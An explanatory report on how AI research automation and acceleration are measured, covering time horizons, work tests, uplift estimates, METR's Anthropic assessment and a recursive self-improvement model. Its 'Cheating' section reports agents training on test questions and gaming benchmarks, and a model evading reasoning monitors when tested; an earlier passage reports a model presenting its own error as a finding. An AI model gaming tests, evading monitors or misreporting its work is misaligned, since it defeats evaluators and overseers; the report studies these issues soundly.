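METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

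p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), so if β is 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not the time an agent spends working, which is usually several times shorter than a person would need. An agent does not have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

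METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that AI models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than threefold growth per year. Kinniment and colleagues now find a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

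Time horizons account for the size of a task, which the Automation Levels leave out. A model with a one-hour horizon might lead at AL4 on a bug fix, but someone would have to divide a week's project into pieces for it. A model with a 27-hour horizon could take on several days' work from a single request if success was easy to define.

The measurement gets less precise as models improve. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in the data can change the estimate a lot. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra estimates about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

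Adding longer tasks helps, but they are expensive to make because METR needs skilled people to spend days on each one, and some of those people will fail. Cotra notes that METR has often had to guess the human times for its longest tasks. According to a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, the human results for RE-Bench and another task set took several researcher-years to collect and are still incomplete. The reply also points out that most jobs of more than 16 hours are not self-contained, so a longer benchmark task may be less like real work than a short one.

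### Research judgement

A long time horizon does not show that a model would choose a worthwhile experiment. Anthropic's next-step test, described earlier, comes closer to measuring that ability. The best model's win rate against the researcher's own choice rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Those figures come from moments when the researcher had taken a detour, so a 50% win rate would not mean parity with researchers. Models won only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well, so the overall win rate depends on how often researchers take detours. If one decision in five were a detour, a model with these two win rates would win about 29% of the time. It could still be useful as a second opinion, although nobody knows at the time which decisions are detours.

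The judge, another copy of Claude, may also be biased. It has the results of the researcher's choice, but nobody ran the experiments the models proposed, so it has to estimate their results. It may also favor proposals that sound like its own. The rise over five months is better evidence than either win rate, since a constant bias would affect both models.

Anthropic's automated project on weak models supervising stronger ones went further by letting agents run their own experiments. The agents easily beat the two human researchers, but they had far more working time. Two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80 hours, and the agents used 800. The agents cost $18,000 in total, or about $22 per agent-hour, so the result is an impressive demonstration of cheap, persistent search. It is weaker evidence of judgement, because the agents had a set question and a score to raise.

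METR's November report included tasks without such a score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are close to running a research programme alone.

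### Open-ended work

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, it tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. People graded the output against a rubric, where a score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task.

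The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An error like this is worse than an unfinished task because the report looks complete.

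*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be careful with any benchmark that uses a model as judge.

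The absence of any pass is slightly less striking because Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps retiring tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. A count of retired tasks would be a useful addition to the average score.

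An average of 82% may also be closer to automation than the lack of passes suggests. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. It would meet all ten in about 1% of attempts if that chance were 65%, 14% if it were 82%, and 60% if it were 95%. Real rubric items differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues suspect models are passing the easier ones. But the example shows how a steady rise in the average could produce few passes for a long time and then many.

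### Which levels the tests can separate

The table matches the tests with Automation Levels. The matches are approximate because the levels describe working arrangements, while most of the tests measure what a model can do unaided.

| Test | What it can help to separate | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PaperBench | AL2 from AL4 on engineering tasks | Which of two strong models is better; who would have had the idea |
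| PostTrainBench | AL3 from AL5 on one stage of training | Whether the agent would have chosen this problem |
| NanoGPT speedrun | AI that is worth using for small gains from AI that is worth using for large ones | Whether it can find original ideas |
| Time horizons | Small tasks from large ones at AL4 | Anything longer than the test's own tasks; work that a program can't score |
| Next-step test | AL3 from AL4 on decisions within a project | Whether the model's proposals would have worked |
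| Epoch AI's work test | AL4, where a person corrects the output, from AL5 | How the model does in larger organisations with other kinds of work |

An agent that post-trained a model well on PostTrainBench with no human help would reach AL5 on that task by Epoch AI's definition, but not by Anthropic's, which also requires the AI to identify the problem.

### Why checkable tasks are ahead

Models are much better at tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement.

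Part of the reason is that in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and learns from those that score well, so developers need a quick and reliable way to score them. They have one for code and mathematics but not for the choice of a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the recent speed-up in benchmark scores may not extend to tasks that are hard to verify.

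A checker also makes an unreliable model more useful. If a model has an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, and a checker can identify a successful one. Without a checker, somebody has to examine all seven. In practice, retrying helps less because failures tend to repeat. For GPT-5, a third of the tasks near its time horizon had mixed results across attempts. Retrying could help only on those tasks, which would raise its success rate from about half to about two-thirds.

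In autumn 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete the company's research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

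Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October rates, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, less than a tenth of 27 hours. A curve fitted to two points is rough, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so this horizon doubled roughly every five months.

Critics of time horizons emphasize gaps like this. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than the benchmarks do, and that the difference is growing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and finds it hard to say whether the benchmark measures anything meaningful. Witkin lists differences from real-world work that METR has acknowledged: its original tasks were scored automatically, involved no other agents, and rarely punished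 mistakes or required careful use of limited resources.

Naam is right that the 27-hour figure should not be read as the length of an ordinary research job that AI can do. METR says much the same, and adds that its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. METR's figure also covers the best public models on complete, clearly written tasks, whereas OpenAI's rates cover whatever its staff asked agents to do, including requests that were vague or changed halfway through. Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because agents improved quickly on OpenAI's real tasks as well. Although the benchmark indicates the direction of change reasonably well, it is a poor guide to how much work a company can hand over to AI.

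### Cheating

A high score is evidence of ability only if the agent did the task as intended. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Nobody had told the models to cheat in the evaluations it studied.

Agents have cheated on several of the tests described here. On PostTrainBench, some trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. In the NanoGPT speedrun, agents took shortcuts that improved the measured time but would have been useless in practice. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a form of cheating it calls solution contamination, in which an agent finds information about the answer that it would not have in the realistic version of the task.

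Moderate cheating can inflate a time horizon considerably. Suppose a model appears to succeed at half of all 27-hour tasks, but a fifth of those successes are cheats. Its true success rate is 40%, and if β is 1, the corrected horizon is 18 hours. METR therefore searches its runs for signs of cheating and has several people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a figure.

Such checks will miss some cases, so UK AISI, which used a language model to read the records of each run, treats its counts as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and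 in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A low cheating rate from such a model may reflect honest work, caution when it thinks it is being watched, or both.

### What a benchmark for the highest levels would need

The highest stages on most scales involve AI that develops its own successors, which takes more than one round to test. PostTrainBench covers a single round, in which the agent trains a small model that is never used as the agent itself. A benchmark for the highest stages would have each model build the next on the same budget. Like any test for compounding, it would need at least three generations of builder and a swap test at each step.

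The builder would also have to choose what to improve. The designers could give it a broad aim, such as a better research assistant, and leave it to find the weaknesses. The tests must then be kept secret from the builder, because a builder with access to the questions can train its successor to answer them. An outside organisation could hold the tests and use new ones for each generation, since the old ones might appear in later models' training data. For work that a program can't score, people would have to grade the results without knowing which model or person produced them.

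The contributors METR interviewed about the NanoGPT speedrun had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so a fair comparison has to count agents' failed experiments too. It also has to count the hours people spend choosing the task, repairing broken runs and checking for cheating. The $18,000 for Anthropic's automated project covered computing but not the work of the people who picked the question and wrote the scoring rule.

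Finally, a team of researchers would need the same starting model, budget and sealed tests. They should be free to use AI tools, as researchers at AI companies already do, because the aim at this level is to find out how much people still add. Running the whole comparison several times would cost far more than any benchmark described here, and only an AI company or a government is likely to have the computing power.

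## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Benchmarks mostly test AI working alone, but AI companies mostly use it alongside people. Estimates of how much this speeds up research come from counting code, surveying staff, running controlled trials and tracking how quickly new models improve. For Anthropic in 2026, these estimates range from about 1.5 times to 12 times. Much of this variation arises because the estimates measure different quantities.

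### From code to capability

The amount of code a company writes is the easiest quantity to count. Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Research speed-up is how much faster the company finds ways to improve its models, which depends on people's work and on computing power for experiments. Acceleration is the rate at which the models' capabilities improve, divided by the rate in an earlier period. It depends on research and on the computing power used for training.

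A large increase in code may therefore produce only a small acceleration, because something else limits progress at each step. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the basic reason in the 1960s, in connection with computers that run parts of a program in parallel. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 of them ten times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, but the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 19 hours. It is about 5.3 times faster, not ten times. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster,

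speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up a project when it does only part of the work. If AI did 90% of a 100-hour project instantly, the rest would still take 10 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 10 times. Reducing the unchanged part from 10% to 5% would raise that limit to 20 times. A company that has automated most of its research can therefore gain more from automating the last few tasks than from making AI faster at the tasks it already does.

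Amdahl's law applies to a fixed set of tasks done one after another, but researchers with coding agents change which tasks they do. They write much more code because it now takes less effort, which makes their gains harder to measure.

### Counting code

Anthropic reported that it merged eight times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate the uplift this implies. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.

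The model treats a researcher's output Y as a combination of code, C, and everything else, N, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β).

The key parameter, β, is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor M and everything else stays the same, the uplift is

U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift U is about 2.8. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, U would be about 1.9, and if they had spent 70%, it would be about 4.3.

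Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.8 for the same case, in which half the work becomes eight times faster. It assumes that researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions, whereas Kwa's model lets extra code make up for some of the other work. For example, a researcher who can test ten versions of an idea with little effort may spend less time deciding which one to test.

Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other work. If it could not replace any, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code as before, so an eightfold increase rules out this extreme unless much of the code is wasted. Across a wide range of less extreme assumptions, the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 3.07, because changes in coding speed and in the share of time spent coding almost cancel out when code output rises about eightfold. Where code replaces other work least easily, researchers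 would now spend only 17% of their time on coding and would need to write code 23 times faster to produce that much. Where it does so most easily, they would spend 95% of their time on coding and need to write it only 4.2 times faster.

This makes the estimate robust to one uncertainty, but a line of code may also be worth less than it used to be, because AI may write longer code for the same function. In a 2025 METR trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold figure by 1.83, a central estimate from that trial, gives a 4.4-fold increase. Kwa combined this with a version of the model where AI helps less with important code, and got an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

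Longer code probably cannot explain most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and reached 5.8 times the next quarter. For longer code to explain that jump, the newer models would have to write more than twice as much code for the same job, and Kwa's impression is that they don't.

People may also write code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to visualise how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. A reader of Kwa's analysis on LessWrong described a similar experience in product development, where a team could test more ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before.

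On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is a reasonable reading of the code figures, but it depends on a guess about how researchers used to spend their time. Anthropic could replace that guess with data.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much more they get done with AI. In March 2026, the median answer was about four times as much. In informal Slack polls in October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported getting around 12 times as much done on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

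Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. METR had made similar objections to an earlier survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, including objections to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

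A more basic problem is that "four times as productive" has several meanings. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes four of them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

- Serial labour acceleration is how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to do as well as it does with AI.
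- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times more staff of the same quality the company would need, without AI, to do as well.
- Current work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The fraction of work done by AI is a share, such as the percentage of code that AI writes.

A fourfold parallel acceleration is worth much less than a fourfold serial one, because four people can't always do in one week what one person does in four weeks. Current work acceleration, which compares how long the work done with AI would have taken without it, can be even larger when the gain in useful output is small. For example, a researcher might spend 30 hours a week on work that AI does not speed up, and 10 hours directing agents to build tools that would take 200 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 230 hours, almost six times as long as the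 40 hours it took. But nobody would have spent 200 hours on those tools. If they are as useful as 20 hours of the researcher's normal work, the week produced the equivalent of 50 hours of work instead of 40, an uplift of 1.25.

Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for publishing the fourfold figure without explaining exactly what it asked in the survey, how long people spent answering or how far it believed the result. In the spring, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the serial labour acceleration was about 1.55. He proposes surveying people who understand the different definitions, ideally through a third party.

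Even a precise uplift figure needs converting before anyone can compare it with the progress of models. Greenblatt assumes that research progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments, with slightly more weight on labour. If people effectively work L times faster and experiment computing changes by a factor K, the speed-up of research is

R = L^0.55 × K^0.45.

Research accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in models on Greenblatt's estimate, and larger training runs for the rest. If training runs keep growing at their usual rate,

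acceleration = (2/3) × R + 1/3.

The table applies this to the estimates so far, holding the computing power for experiments fixed. It treats every figure as a serial labour acceleration, which the staff surveys may not have measured.

| Estimate of uplift | Uplift (L) | Speed-up of research (R) | Acceleration of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, from code output | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
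| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The exponents are uncertain. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible that labour's exponent is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. Over that range, a fourfold uplift gives an acceleration of about 1.3 to 2.1.

Anthropic interpreted its March survey quite differently. In April it wrote that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and estimated that a doubling would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times the fourfold uplift it had observed. Greenblatt's formula requires only about 5.3 times, and Kwa puts it at 3.5, using the formula for R without the final step for training runs. Anthropic's estimate makes sense only if staff answers have little to do with serial labour acceleration. In that case the fourfold figure was a poor measure of how fast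 the company was moving, and Anthropic should have explained what the figure meant.

### Controlled trials

A randomized trial avoids these problems by comparing similar work done with and without AI. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

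The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used models from early 2025 and some had little experience with AI. It still shows that people can get even the direction of an effect wrong. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. An error of that size would only reduce October's figure of 12 to about 8, so misperception alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the staff polls and the other estimates. Different ideas of productivity probably explain more of it.

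METR later found that it could not repeat the experiment as a randomised trial because, according to Kwa, developers had come to strongly prefer using AI. When developers refuse to do certain tasks by hand, the trial loses the tasks on which AI helps most, so its results understate AI's effect. METR instead surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who reported an average uplift of around 2. This is lower than the figure Anthropic's staff gave, but it is also self-reported.

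An AI company could still run a useful trial by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the trial would measure how much the newest model adds. Because it would measure teams on their current projects, it would miss any benefit that spreads through the whole company, such as a better training method that every team then uses.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

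For its November 2026 assessment, METR first looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and then tried to work out why, rather than adding up the gains of individuals. Its staff spent 11 weeks on this, from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to training and computing figures, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, headcounts and records of who had contributed to which advances. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics.

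METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Item response theory, a statistical method, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. To detect acceleration, they fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

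Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects doubts about the index, while the interval covers only uncertainty in the statistical fit.

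Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is not evidence that progress sped up again in the autumn. METR's estimates of time horizons, described in the previous section, give a similar ratio, since the doubling time fell from about seven months to 3.6. But they cover the whole industry and an earlier period that starts in 2019, so the close agreement is partly luck.

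The result surprised many people who study the question. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR explains that a company's progress depends heavily on growing computing power, and that further improvements tend to get harder to find. Some other input would probably have to grow very fast for progress to double in speed.

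METR first considered training compute, the computing power used to build models. Steady growth in compute had already contributed to the earlier rate of progress, so only faster growth could explain the acceleration. After examining Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, METR was confident that faster growth had not caused it.

METR then concluded that most of the current acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. According to Infobae, METR estimated AI's share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, though METR found them hard to interpret. METR also thinks that AI's contribution grew over time and that other causes played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

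Greenblatt's formula offers a rough check on METR's attribution. If Anthropic's models improve at 1.9 times the earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would bring the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one. With experiment computing held fixed, that would require an uplift of about 3.8. This is far below the 12 that staff reported in October, but above Kwa's estimate of 2.5, which was based on code written in the spring, before the newest models existed. METR's attribution is therefore plausible even if the staff polls overstate the uplift, but the formula's exponents are too uncertain to confirm it.

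Staff credited AI assistance more than autonomous work, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A doubling of progress has therefore not required an AI that can replace researchers, so acceleration and Automation Levels have to be measured separately.

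METR also looked for bottlenecks, meaning limits that could stop progress. It found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this finding, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Without a serious bottleneck, progress could continue, but whether the pace would keep rising depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next.

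### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The public can read METR's conclusions, its main estimate from the index and a summary of the kinds of data it examined, but not most of the reasoning that connects the data to the conclusions. The analysis of bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders can't judge whether METR overlooked one. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, though METR did find that Anthropic's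 August risk report had understated it.

Some of the missing evidence would be hard to judge even with full access. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in a rough doubling but still disagreed among themselves. Readers cannot tell which disagreements mattered without seeing the evidence.

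McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because the redacted details could help other developers. That risk is a serious reason not to publish the details, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could increase the danger METR was trying to assess. But it does not prevent a second outside group from examining them in confidence.

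METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. The greater concern here is that METR relied on what Anthropic provided. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data, and two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR to collect and analyse the rest. METR describes the information it received as relatively narrow. The scores of the unreleased models are easier to check, because outsiders can test those models if Anthropic releases them.

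### Other explanations for the acceleration

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist challenges METR's explanation most directly, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In 2024, the best scores on the public version of the index began to rise about twice as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and estimates that the rate increased by 90%. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

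nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models and did not appear in Anthropic's. Anthropic's scores started to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company therefore seems to have sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later. If so, coding agents need not have caused its acceleration.

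METR accepts part of this. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and one reason it gives that its estimate may be too high is that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Its claim that AI accounts for most of the acceleration is about October 2026. Reasoning training could have started the speed-up, with AI assistance sustaining it later. But nostalgebraist's argument is still a problem for this explanation, because OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, so improvement in its models should have sped up a second time. The public scores are too sparse and noisy to rule out a second speed-up, and OpenAI has had no comparable outside assessment.

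Computing power used for experiments could also explain some of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls to less than half after allowing for the extra experiments.

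Labour and computing power make each other more useful, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit for faster research between them. In a simplified example based on Greenblatt's formula, AI doubles a company's effective labour, the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, and research goes twice as fast. AI alone would have made research 1.46 times as fast, which is 46% of the increase. Extra computing power alone would have made it 1.37 times as fast, which is 37% of the increase, so counting computing power first leaves 63% for AI.

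The disagreement over shares matters more for predicting what would change the acceleration than for measuring it. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was still an indirect cause. Even then, limiting computing power for experiments would slow research, which is why Tadepalli favours regulating that computing power.

METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the acceleration because it relies on checkable tasks, but notes that the index has sometimes underestimated growth in real-world effects.

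More frequent releases can also make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't. If a company starts releasing a model every two months instead of every six, its best public score will be more up to date, even if the underlying work is no faster. Epoch AI tests for this by drawing straight lines between successive record scores, so that the trend doesn't depend on how often new models appear. Including unreleased models, as METR did, also makes the measurement less dependent on when companies release them.

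Growth across the whole industry can also speed up without any company growing faster than before, because the faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* illustrates this with revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the industry's growth rate rose as Anthropic's share grew, even though neither company's growth had sped up. METR avoided this problem by studying one company over time.

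Later data could help separate the explanations. If reasoning training caused a single speed-up, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate. If AI assistance is the main cause, the scores should rise even faster as the assistants improve, and so should those of other companies that rely on AI assistants. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently increased again, which supports the AI assistance explanation, but faster growth in computing power for experiments could produce the same pattern. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power Anthropic uses for experiments each quarter to tell these two causes apart.

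## When faster research becomes self-amplifying

A company could double its research pace with AI without setting off the explosion that Good predicted. The highest stage for an organisation would require self-amplification, in which each round of improvement leads to a larger one. Repeated swap tests could show this in a single system. For whole companies, researchers have tried to express the condition as a ratio they could estimate from separate measurements.

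### A ratio for the research loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, models a research organisation as a whole, including its staff. The model uses five quantities:

- Capability, x, measures how cheaply the organisation's AI can do a fixed set of research tasks. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps are equal percentage improvements.
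- Recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which a 1% rise in capability would speed up research if nothing got in the way.
- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system.
- Rising difficulty, σ, is the percentage by which a 1% rise in capability slows research, because the easier improvements are gone.
- Delay, τ, is the time before an improvement comes back as better AI for doing research.

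The speed of progress at any moment is

speed = r × f(x) × e^Φ.

Here r is the baseline pace set by people and computing power, f(x) falls as progress gets harder, and Φ is the feedback from the capability the organisation had one delay earlier. Each small rise in x lowers f by a proportion σ and, after the delay, raises the feedback term by a proportion χa.

Now suppose a lucky discovery puts the company slightly ahead of its expected path. The lead slows research, because the company now faces harder problems, and later speeds it up, because the company has better AI. If v is the usual speed, the lead changes at the rate

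v × (χa × lead one delay ago − σ × lead now).

The lead grows if the feedback outweighs the difficulty, so the outcome depends on the ratio

R = χa/σ.

For example, if a 1% rise in capability could speed up research by 0.8%, but only half of that speedup reaches the next system, the feedback is 0.4%. If the same rise makes research 0.8% slower, R is 0.5.

Burtsev calls R a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects. With R at 0.5, a 10% gain leads to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. The company is never a full 20% ahead of its expected path, because rising difficulty shrinks the earlier gains while the later ones are still arriving. If R stays at 1.1, a 10% gain leads to 11%, then 12.1%, and the gains keep growing, with the eighth in the series reaching nearly 20%.

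### Fast progress below 1, slow progress above it

The baseline pace r does not appear in R. A company that doubles its staff and chips will progress faster, but each improvement will contribute no more to the next one than before.

Feedback also speeds up progress when R is below 1. If the baseline pace grows steadily and R and the difficulty stay constant, the model eventually settles at

pace = pace without feedback / (1 − R).

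An R of 0.5 doubles the pace, and an R of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. A company at either level would still slow down if it stopped adding people and computing power. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before is not evidence that R has passed 1, because a rise from near zero to 0.5 could produce the same doubling.

When R is just above 1, amplification can be too slow to notice. Suppose rising difficulty alone would slow research by about 40% a year, and improvements take half a year to produce better research AI. With R at 1.1, a lead would grow by only 4% a year, which would be impossible to detect in noisy benchmark scores. With R at 2, the lead would double about every two years.

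More research effort makes a lead grow faster, but only up to a rate of ln R/τ. With R at 1.1 and a delay τ of half a year, a lead would take at least 3.6 years to double, however much the company spent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also emphasises the time it takes to go round the loop. In some models of an intelligence explosion, capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time for each trip round the loop shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential if it doesn't.

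R can also fall back below 1. In the main scenarios, Burtsev assumes that a given approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets harder as capability nears it. The table gives the time to get halfway to the limit, which Burtsev labels artificial general intelligence, and then four-fifths of the way, labelled superintelligence. The peak values of R follow from the model's equations.

| Recursive gain (a) | Peak R | Years to halfway | Further years to four-fifths |
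|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

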